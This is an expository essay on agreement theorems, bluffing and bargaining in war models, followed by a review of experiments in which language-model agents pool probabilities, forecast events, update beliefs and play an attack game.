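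Yet there is an equilibrium with war in eight cases out of nine. Suppose Alice has no weakness and expects Bob to attack unless he has one. Her choice makes a difference only if he holds back, in which case he has a weakness and fighting is worth 0.55 to her. So she attacks, and he reasons in the same way. In another equilibrium, there is no war. Which equilibrium they reach depends on whether they take restraint as a sign of weakness, and exchanging estimates before the crisis would not settle that by itself.

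### Rivals with different priors

In all these cases, rivals with a common prior fight because of how they act on their private information, but rivals with different priors may fight even after sharing everything they know. Smith and Stam (2006), in *Divergent Beliefs in "Bargaining and the Nature of War"*, defend their 2004 model, in which two nations bargain while holding different priors about which would win a war fought to a decisive end. Fey and Ramsay (2005), in *The Common Priors Assumption*, accept that such models are mathematically consistent but disagree with Smith and Stam's reasons for dropping the common prior.

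In the scouts example, Alice's prior is 0.8 and Bob's is 0.2, and after each hears from one scout, their estimates are 0.571 and 0.429. If each side loses 0.1 by fighting, war is worth 0.471 to each, so an even draw suits them both as long as neither considers what the other's acceptance reveals. Honestly exchanging estimates returns them to 0.8 and 0.2, which makes war more likely because no draw then suits both unless their combined losses from fighting are at least 0.6.

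Observers may find it hard to tell whether such a war came from different priors or from bad reasoning. Fey and Ramsay proved in 2007 that every finite game between rational players with different priors has a counterpart with the same incentives in which the players share a prior but misread their information, and that the reverse also holds. Fey and Ramsay prefer to describe the players as misreading information because that explains the disagreement, while a difference in priors does not.

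### Why a rival would exaggerate

The message limits also assume that the rivals report honestly, but each has a motive not to. Suppose each side is equally likely to be strong or weak, and only that side knows which. A strong side beats a weak one 90% of the time, and sides of equal strength are equally likely to win. This is a case of the symmetric model in Fey and Ramsay's 2016 paper. A strong side estimates its chance of winning at 0.7, and a weak side at 0.3. Suppose also that fighting lowers each side's payoff by 0.15.

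Two equally matched sides each have a 0.5 chance of winning, and a strong side has a 0.9 chance against a weak one. If Alice and Bob are both strong, Alice puts her chance of winning at 0.7 and Bob puts it at 0.3, so the gap of 0.4 exceeds the total cost of conflict, which is 0.3. An honest exchange of estimates would close the gap at once, because each estimate reveals the speaker's strength.

If Alice is weak but announces 0.7 and Bob believes her, the odds he gives her rise from 0.5 to 0.9 when he is weak and from 0.1 to 0.5 when he is strong. She gains 0.4 either way, without having to fight, because he accepts the new odds. Every weak rival would therefore claim to be strong. A listener who understood this would learn nothing from the claim, and the estimates would stay where they were however long the rivals talked. Fearon made this incentive to exaggerate central to his explanation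 of war.

In a dispute, a strong side wants the other to know that it is strong, but can't easily show it because a weak side would behave in the same way. Slantchev and Tarar point out that a trader with good information instead wants to look weak, so that others will take the bet, and a trader with poor information has no reason to pretend. This limits what we can learn about war from the no-trade theorems, because agreeing to a bet is evidence of confidence, while threatening to fight may be a bluff.

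### When a procedure can guarantee peace

Alice and Bob might try to improve on exchanging estimates by using a mediator, sealed bids or many rounds of offers. Fey and Ramsay (2007) found that, in certain cases, no procedure can guarantee peace if one side alone can start a war. The example with strong and weak sides is one of these cases.

1. Suppose some procedure always ends in peace. Everything Alice can do in it then leads to some average share of the prize.
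2. A weak Alice can do whatever a strong Alice would do, and the reverse. Since there is never a fight, her real strength doesn't affect what she gets. Both versions of her must therefore expect the same share, or one would copy the other.
3. A strong Alice can expect 0.7 − 0.15 = 0.55 by refusing the procedure and fighting, so the share must be at least 0.55.
4. The same is true of Bob, but the two shares add up to only 1.

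If fighting cost each side 0.2 or more, the shares would only have to be 0.5 each, and an even draw would satisfy everyone.

The same steps work whenever the two sides' strengths are independent. A procedure can guarantee peace only if the highest estimate Alice might have exceeds the lowest Bob might have by no more than the total cost of fighting. In that case, a draw at fixed odds would satisfy both sides whatever their estimates, so they don't need to exchange estimates to guarantee peace.

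Uncertainty about costs is easier to deal with. If both sides know that Alice's chance of winning is 0.6 and are unsure only how much a war would hurt the other, both would do better with a lottery that gives Alice a 0.6 chance than with fighting, whatever the costs are. Fey and Ramsay (2011) note that in this case some settlement always suits both sides.

Rivals can still make honesty pay if they accept some risk of war. Return to fighting costs of 0.15, and suppose that both sides state their strength under these rules:

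- two sides that claim to be weak draw at even odds;
- a side that claims to be strong gets odds of 0.75 against one that claims to be weak;
- two sides that claim to be strong fight ten times out of eleven and otherwise draw at even odds.

If Bob is honest, a weak Alice who tells the truth gets 0.5 or 0.25, which averages 0.375. If she claims to be strong, she gets 0.75 when Bob is weak. When he is strong, she averages zero, because an occasional even split offsets the more frequent wars, which are worth −0.05 to her. Her overall average is again 0.375, so she gains nothing by lying. A strong Alice expects about 0.557, slightly more than the 0.55 she would get by fighting at once.

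These rules end in war in about 23% of disputes, always between two strong sides that have told each other the truth. Both would then prefer an even draw, but if they could switch to one, a weak side would again have a reason to bluff. Slantchev and Tarar argue more generally that a signal of strength must usually carry a risk of war to be informative. When war is less damaging, that risk may not be enough to deter bluffing. If each side lost only 0.1 by fighting, a strong side would need odds of 0.8 against a weak one, and a weak side would gain from bluffing even if two claims of strength always led to war.

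### Proof instead of claims

Bluffing works only because a weak side can say whatever a strong side can. Suppose a strong side can prove its strength, for example by letting inspectors count its troops, and a weak side cannot fake the proof. A strong Alice will then want to supply it, since it raises her odds by 0.4. Bob concludes that an Alice who supplies no proof is weak. Both strengths become known, and the rivals draw lots at the odds that match their strengths, 0.9, 0.5 or 0.1, which both prefer to fighting.

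When there are many levels of strength, the strongest side proves its strength to avoid being taken for an average one. The next strongest is then the best of those that stay silent, so it does the same, and this continues until only the weakest has nothing to gain from proof. The result is peace, which no procedure based on unsupported claims could guarantee.

The argument fails if giving the proof weakens the side that gives it. Suppose inspecting Alice's army shows Bob where to attack it, which lowers her chance against a strong Bob from 0.5 to 0.3. After the inspection, fighting is worth 0.7 − 0.15 = 0.55 to him, so he refuses the even draw he would otherwise have accepted. Alice can foresee this and may keep quiet, so her silence no longer shows that she is weak.

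Alice would be safe if Bob had to accept the odds before he saw the evidence. He could promise to draw at whatever odds the evidence supported, calculated as if there had been no inspection, and she could refuse to show anything to a rival who had not made that promise. People would find it hard to rely on such a promise, but computer programs that can read each other's code might be able to, because each can check that the other will keep its word. In 2022, Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton studied agents of this kind, giving them a device that discloses private information depending on what the other agent has committed to do. They proved that, under suitable conditions, such agents can reach efficient outcomes without a mediator. In a dispute like Alice and Bob's, an efficient outcome is one without a fight.

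To solve Powell's problem, the commitment must also bind the loser of the draw to hand over the prize. Proof does not bring rivals with different priors into agreement.

### When both sides can know that their odds agree

Suppose disclosure works, and Alice and Bob go on exchanging estimates until it is common knowledge that they are equal. Lehrer and Samet (2011), in *Agreeing to agree*, asked when two agents can reach this point with a shared estimate strictly between 0 and 1. For some common prior to allow it, there must be a finite, nonempty set of states F that meets two conditions:

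- in every state in F, it is common knowledge that neither agent knows whether the event is true;
- this is still the case after both agents learn publicly that the true state is in F.

One of Lehrer and Samet's examples, about the profits of two firms, also applies to armies. Each side's strength can be any whole number, positive or negative, and each side knows only its own. Bob's side wins if it is stronger, and Alice's wins otherwise. Neither can be sure of the result, since the other's number could be higher or lower. Yet they cannot have common knowledge that they share an estimate of Bob's chance of winning strictly between 0 and 1, whatever their common prior.

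To see why, suppose a finite set F meets the conditions, and let m be Alice's greatest strength in it. If she has strength m and learns that the state is in F, she must still be unsure who would win. So F must include a state in which her strength is m and Bob's is some greater number n. But if Bob has strength n and learns that the state is in F, he knows that Alice's strength is at most m, and so that he would win. This contradicts the requirement that he be unsure.

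The same reasoning applies after any number of announcements, because each side still knows its own strength. If the stronger side always wins, a conversation between Alice and Bob cannot end with common knowledge that both put her chance at 0.6. When it ends in agreement, both know who would win. They could still draw lots for the prize, but only if the side that would win is almost certain to get it, because that side will not accept a chance lower than 1 minus its cost of fighting.

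The obstacle disappears if luck affects the result. A state must then describe the result as well as the two strengths, so "Alice 7, Bob 5, Alice's side wins" and "Alice 7, Bob 5, Bob's side wins" are different states that neither side can tell apart. These two states can serve as F, and both conditions hold as long as neither side is ever strong enough to be sure of the result. If a side can be that strong, the rivals must first make it public that neither is. Lehrer and Samet's theorem then implies that, under some common prior, the rivals can have common knowledge that they assign the same probability to a win for Alice's side. Making both strengths public produces this common knowledge under any common prior that gives the pair of strengths a positive probability, because neither side has private information left. They can then draw lots with that probability, say 0.7, each knowing that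 the other thinks it fair.

This is possible even without luck. In the fight over the valley, the two choices of road completely determine the result, yet the four possible pairs of choices meet both conditions. Lehrer and Samet's obstacle therefore applies to contests that the stronger side is sure to win, but not to every contest in which the facts decide the result.

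## What language-model agents do when they exchange estimates

Language models can play the parts of Alice and Bob. In several recent experiments, the evidence is divided between models that have to talk to combine it. Each agent is usually one copy of a model with its own prompt. The theorems assume that agents share a prior, update by conditioning and can work out what a message implies. The experiments allow at least a rough check of each assumption.

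The strongest models in these experiments are GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from 2025. The newest models tested are smaller, such as GPT-5.4-mini and Qwen3.5-27B. By December 2026 the leading companies had released much stronger models, which none of these experiments tested. Those models may not make the same mistakes, but the limits the experiments found on what a message can convey apply to any model.

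### When probabilities carry enough information

Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, devised tasks with exact Bayesian answers and gave them to three small models, Qwen3.5-9B, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma-4-E4B. In the monitoring task, three agents judge whether a machine is faulty. All three see the same inspection result, and each also sees a reading from a private sensor that is right 70% of the time. Each agent reports a probability, and a formula combines the reports.

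A formula that combines the agents' estimates must count the inspection they all saw only once. Suppose the inspection is right 75% of the time and indicates a fault, which by itself gives odds of 3 to 1. Each agent also sees one sensor. Two sensors indicate a fault and the third does not, so the agents' odds are 7 to 1, 7 to 1 and 9 to 7. Multiplying these gives 63 to 1, a probability of 0.98, which is far too high because it counts the inspection three times. Dividing by 3 twice removes the two extra copies and leaves 7 to 1, or 0.875, which is the probability given all the evidence. Averaging the three probabilities gives 0.77.

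With this correction, both Qwen models' reports gave the exact answer for all 32 possible patterns of readings. Gemma got 8 of its 96 private probabilities wrong, so its pooled answers were slightly worse. The sensors' errors are independent, so the private readings are substitutes in Kong and Schoenebeck's sense, and the theory predicts that reporting probabilities is enough.

In the compatibility task, two agents have to say whether a product fits a customer's order. One knows the connector, capacity and temperature rating that the customer ordered, and the other knows those of the product that arrived. Matching the connectors is an XOR problem, since one connector type alone gives no information about whether the two match. Pooling the agents' probabilities gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases for all three models, whereas sending the specifications themselves gave the right answer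 in all 60.

Only 18 of the 64 possible combinations are compatible under the task's rules, so always answering "incompatible" would be right 46 times, and even 44 correct answers is about the same. More rounds would not have helped, because neither agent's estimate ever depends on which connector it has. A better model would not have helped either, because both Qwen models had already reported exactly the right private probabilities.

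Chu and Shen also checked whether theory predicts the size of the loss. They calculated how much worse the best possible forecast becomes when the forecaster sees exact probability reports instead of the evidence behind them. In nine versions of a task that mixed sensor readings with a two-part code, this calculated loss ranged from 0 to 0.693 in logarithmic score. The measured loss for Qwen3.5-27B was always within 0.020 of the calculated one. Qwen3.5-9B was much further off, partly because it miscalculated its own probabilities.

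### Asking first, and misreading the answer

Agents that send facts need to know which facts matter. In the lookup task, one agent holds a manual with 16 or 64 yes-or-no entries, and the other knows which entry they need. Each agent at first gives "yes" a probability of one half, so pooling their probabilities does no better than guessing. Chu and Shen limited messages to 64 tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. Sending as many entries as would fit gave the right answer in 74 of 100 cases. When the agent that knew which entry they needed asked for it first, both Qwen models answered all 100 cases correctly.

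Asking first had no advantage when a compressed copy of the whole manual fitted into one message. The method also depends on the agent asking. Gemma left out the question in 32 of 50 exchanges and got 35 answers right with this method, compared with 37 without it. In the 16 exchanges where both the question and the right entry reached the final reader, the answer was always correct.

Models can also misread a complete message. When the manual had 1,024 entries, Qwen3.5-27B received the compressed manual and each question in full but answered only 22 of 25 correctly. When Chu and Shen gave it the same prompts and eight times as much room to reason, it answered all 25 correctly. More capable models would probably make fewer errors of this kind.

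### Stated probabilities that need correcting

The Qwen models could usually calculate their probabilities exactly, but agents can't do that in most real tasks. In the maze experiments of *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, two agents each see half the squares of a 6-by-6 maze and take turns sending messages for four rounds before choosing each move. They send either the move they prefer or a probability for every move. The researchers tested GPT-5 and three smaller models (GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-4.1-mini) ten times each on 30 mazes.

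GPT-4.1-mini did slightly better when stating probabilities than when naming a move, and every other model did about the same or worse. The researchers then corrected the probabilities with a small neural network trained on 100 mazes. The network took only the speaker's probabilities and the previous message as input, and was meant to make the messages satisfy conversation calibration, the condition used in *Tractable Agreement Protocols*. After four rounds, every model solved at least twice as many mazes with corrected probabilities as with raw ones.

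Some of this gain had little to do with communication. The mazes ran from the top left corner to the bottom right, so the correct move was down or right 97% of the time. A rule that replaced any preference for up or left with even odds on down and right helped GPT-5.4-nano about as much as the network did, because it gave the model a better prior for these mazes. With GPT-5, the network did slightly better than the rule after several rounds, so it had learned more than this prior.

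Agents did worst when they received each other's full responses, including the reasoning. In that condition, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.4-nano solved almost no mazes, although GPT-5.4-nano solved more than 85% when it could see the whole maze. Sending the facts gave a perfect score in the compatibility task, where a program copied a few labelled facts into each message. The maze agents instead had to find what mattered in long stretches of each other's prose.

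### Forecasting real events

Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, tested groups of three agents on 202 questions from a forecasting tournament. Each group consisted of either GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro or three copies of one of them. Each agent made a forecast, read all three forecasts and the reasons for them, and forecast again. The table shows the logarithmic score of the group's median forecast, where lower is better.

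| Group | Evidence | Error before | Error after | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | different for each | 0.475 | 0.453 | 0.18 |
| Different models | the same for all | 0.501 | 0.481 | 0.017 |
| Copies of one model | different for each | 0.517 | 0.525 | 0.72 |
| Copies of one model | the same for all | 0.525 | 0.545 | 0.14 |

Groups of different models improved by about 4%, while groups of copies of the same model did not improve. The evidence for this is weak because only one of the four results is significant, and it would not remain so after a strict correction for running four tests. The experiment is also a weak test of pooling information, because the extra evidence did not make even individual forecasts more accurate.

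Bayesians with a common prior and the same evidence would already have the same estimates. If different models gain from talking when their evidence is identical, they must have started from different priors or made different mistakes in reasoning, and hearing another model's reasons can help correct the mistakes. This would also explain why copies of the same model gained nothing. However, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) notes that the study did not directly measure whether the mixed groups' errors were more varied.

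In *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, Li, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave each agent some documents the others lacked, so that the agents had information to exchange. They took 375 yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Polymarket and collected up to 30 documents on each. They showed three copies of GPT-5.4-mini the most relevant half of the documents and divided the rest among them. They measured error as the average squared difference between the forecast and the result.

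| What the agents do | Error |
|---|---|
| Forecast without talking | 0.206 |
| Exchange probabilities only | 0.211 |
| Exchange probabilities and reasons | 0.178 |
| Exchange probabilities and reasons, with all documents shared | 0.193 |
| Exchange probabilities and reasons for an extra round | 0.196 |

When Li and colleagues ran the best version three times, its error averaged 0.189 with a standard deviation of 0.009, so the last two rows may differ from it only by chance. The failure of bare probabilities seems less likely to be due to chance, and it matters here because agents in the standard protocol exchange only probabilities.

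Li and colleagues explain it with the data processing inequality, which says that processing a signal cannot add information to it. They conclude that agents who exchange only numbers can never learn more about the result. But the inequality would apply only if each new estimate depended only on the agent's previous one. An agent also hears the other agents' numbers, which depend on those agents' evidence. One number was enough for Bob in the reserves example, but only because he knew what Alice would have announced in each state. The models did not know what was in each other's documents, so they could infer little from an estimate of 0.7 alone.

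The forecasts converged quickly, but the groups that converged most were not the most accurate. After one exchange of probabilities and reasons, the variance between the three forecasts fell by 73% when the agents held different documents chosen by relevance, which left about half the typical gap between forecasts. The variance fell by 90 to 92% when the agents all had the same documents or when their private documents were assigned at random, which left about 30% of the gap.

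### Estimates that leave the range they started in

When Bayesian agents exchange estimates, they can move outside the range of their starting estimates, which could not happen if they simply compromised. For example, if Alice and Bob each privately see a different toss of a coin of unknown bias land heads, both put the chance of another head at 2/3, and after exchanging estimates they both say 3/4.

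Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, found that when language models exchange answers, their estimates can also move outside the range of the agents' starting estimates. Three copies of a model diagnosed a patient from the same list of symptoms, then revised their probabilities five times, each time after reading one neighbour's answer. In one run with Llama-3.1-70B, the probability of the correct disease rose from 0.60 to 0.93, above every agent's starting estimate. This probability moved more than 0.10 outside the starting range in 77% of runs with Llama, 23% with Qwen3-32B and 27% with gpt-oss-20b.

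All the agents saw the same symptoms, so this cannot be the effect that moves Alice and Bob from 2/3 to 3/4. Chance could explain some of it. Each run has 3 starting estimates and 15 later ones, so if all 18 were random draws from the same distribution, the highest would be one of the later ones 83% of the time. When Pokharel and Dantu counted any departure of more than 0.02, all three models left the range in about 75% of runs. Only Llama clearly stood out at the larger margin.

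Pokharel and Dantu propose that each agent has a hidden anchor, a belief of its own that keeps pulling on its estimate whatever its neighbour says. They tested this by fitting the anchors to some runs and predicting the changes in others. Anchors improved the predictions for Llama, made no real difference for Qwen and greatly worsened them for gpt-oss. Pokharel and Dantu acknowledge that the positive result comes from one model and that they inferred the anchors from its answers instead of finding them inside it. Llama was also the least accurate of the three, with the right diagnosis in 43% of runs against 57% for the others.

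### Do copies of one model share a prior?

Two copies of a model have the same weights, so the same prompt gives both the same probabilities for what to write next. They seem ideal candidates for a common prior, and their mistakes do tend to coincide. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) gave copies of a model the same 50 questions and recorded which ones each got wrong. The correlation between two copies' errors was 0.68 on average, ranging from 0.59 for Llama to 0.83 for Mistral. If n forecasters have errors with correlation ρ, they are worth about

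n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters, so ten copies are worth 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.68), or about 1.4.

Models from different companies also tend to give similar answers. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites findings that such models choose the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026), the strongest standard models made closely correlated forecasts, while Grok 4 and a specially trained version of gpt-oss-120b differed more from the rest. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their forecasting errors.

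That last measure is weaker evidence of shared beliefs than it seems, because each model's forecasting error is its forecast minus the same result. Suppose half the events happen, and two models' forecasts vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2, independently of each other and of the results. The variance of the results is 0.25 and that of the forecasts is 0.04, so the correlation between the errors is 0.25 / 0.29, or 0.86. Two models with unrelated forecasts could therefore score higher than GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini did.

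Scoring answers as right or wrong avoids this problem, but models may still get the same questions wrong because some questions are hard for everyone. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that whether models agree too much always depends on what one assumes independence would look like and on which models and questions one compares.

Even a perfect match would not establish that copies of a model have a common prior. Copies share a procedure for turning prompts into answers, but they have a common prior only if those answers could come from conditioning one fixed set of probabilities on different evidence. The test from the no-trade theorems also requires each agent's beliefs about the other's evidence, which these studies did not collect. Copies given different instructions may also have different priors, which matters if one copy acts for Alice and another for Bob.

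### Do models update as Bayes' rule requires?

A Bayesian does not expect her own estimate to rise or fall on average, because she would already have adjusted it. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models meet this standard by fitting a straight line that relates a model's initial estimates to how much they change during its reasoning. For a Bayesian with a correct prior, the slope should be zero. A positive slope means that high estimates tend to rise and low ones tend to fall, so the model becomes more convinced of its initial view.

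Researchers tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two Llama 4 models on event forecasts, contested opinions and decisions about whether to accept scientific papers. They measured the slope of the change in a model's estimate against its starting estimate. When a model reasoned alone, the slope was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, subject and instructions. It averaged 0.037 for forecasts. At that rate, the gap between an estimate that starts at 0.9 and one that starts at 0.1 widens by about 0.03 with each step of reasoning. Forecasts were less accurate where the slope was further from zero.

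The results were different when two copies of a model debated each other. On forecasts, none of the 18 slopes was significantly different from zero, and 12 were negative. On scientific papers, all 18 were positive, 11 of them significantly. GPT-4o's slope on forecasts was 0.002 with no special instructions and 0.090 when the prompt told it to favour its first opinion, so two copies with different instructions may not update by the same rule.

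The test measures beliefs indirectly, because another model reads the reasoning and assigns a probability to it. Random errors in these probabilities would push the slope below zero, since an estimate that is too high by chance will usually be followed by a lower one. Such errors can't explain the positive slopes, though they might hide some. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) applies the same test with a correction for them. An exact Bayesian with a false prior could also show a slope, because the test assumes that the evidence matches the agent's expectations on average.

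*From Drift to Coherence* (2026) cites experiments from 2024 in which language models violated this requirement even on artificial data as simple as coin tosses. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) compared how models updated their beliefs in games with what Bayes' rule prescribes. In early rounds, the beliefs it inferred from inside the models followed the rule much more closely than the beliefs the models stated. If this gap is common, an agent could announce a worse estimate than its best one without intending to mislead.

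Asking one agent to forecast another's next estimate would be a more direct test, since Hanson's result implies that honest Bayesians with a common prior cannot correctly announce which way the other will disagree. None of these experiments did this, though the diagnosis experiment comes closest. After fitting anchors to two runs of a case, Pokharel and Dantu could predict 44% of the variation in how Llama's estimates changed in a third run. That is a lot for agents meant to be Bayesian, but it is not quite Hanson's test, because the agents had not seen the other two runs. Random variation in a model's answers also makes changes predictable, because an unusually high estimate tends to be followed by a lower one.

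Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose leaving the models as they are and having a separate program do the Bayesian reasoning. The program would treat each model's message as evidence and keep track of the probabilities. The formula that combined the sensor reports in the monitoring task is a simple example, and it worked because its designers knew exactly how the agents' evidence was related. Papamarkou and colleagues recognise that in practice a program may rely on wrong assumptions about this, for example by treating related messages as independent.

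### Does talking prevent war between model agents?

In Chupilkin's *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), two agents repeatedly choose at the same time whether to attack or do nothing, and the game ends as soon as either attacks. The best outcome for an agent is to attack a passive rival, followed by peace, then mutual attack, then doing nothing while the rival attacks. Chupilkin ran four versions: one without messages, one with public messages, one with three agents, and one in which the agents knew the game would last ten rounds. Each model played each version 20 times. The table shows how often games ended in war; the figures for individual models are calculated from the totals and differences he reports.

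| Model | No messages | Messages | Three agents | Known end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini | 90% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 30% | 95% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet | 0% | 0% | 30% | 100% |
| All four | 65% | 42.5% | 81.3% | 100% |

War was about a third less common when agents could send messages, but almost all of that difference arose before any agent had read one. Agents could read a message only in the round after it was sent, and 51 of the 52 wars without messages and 33 of the 34 with them began in the first round. The reduction must have come from the agents' knowledge that they would be able to talk, or from the change in the prompt that told them so.

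The game also lacks the hidden strength that Alice and Bob disagree about, so the players have no estimates to exchange. They cannot choose a lottery or other settlement instead of fighting. Their messages were about intentions. In one game, GPT-5 promised never to attack without announcing it a round in advance, but no rule enforced the promise.
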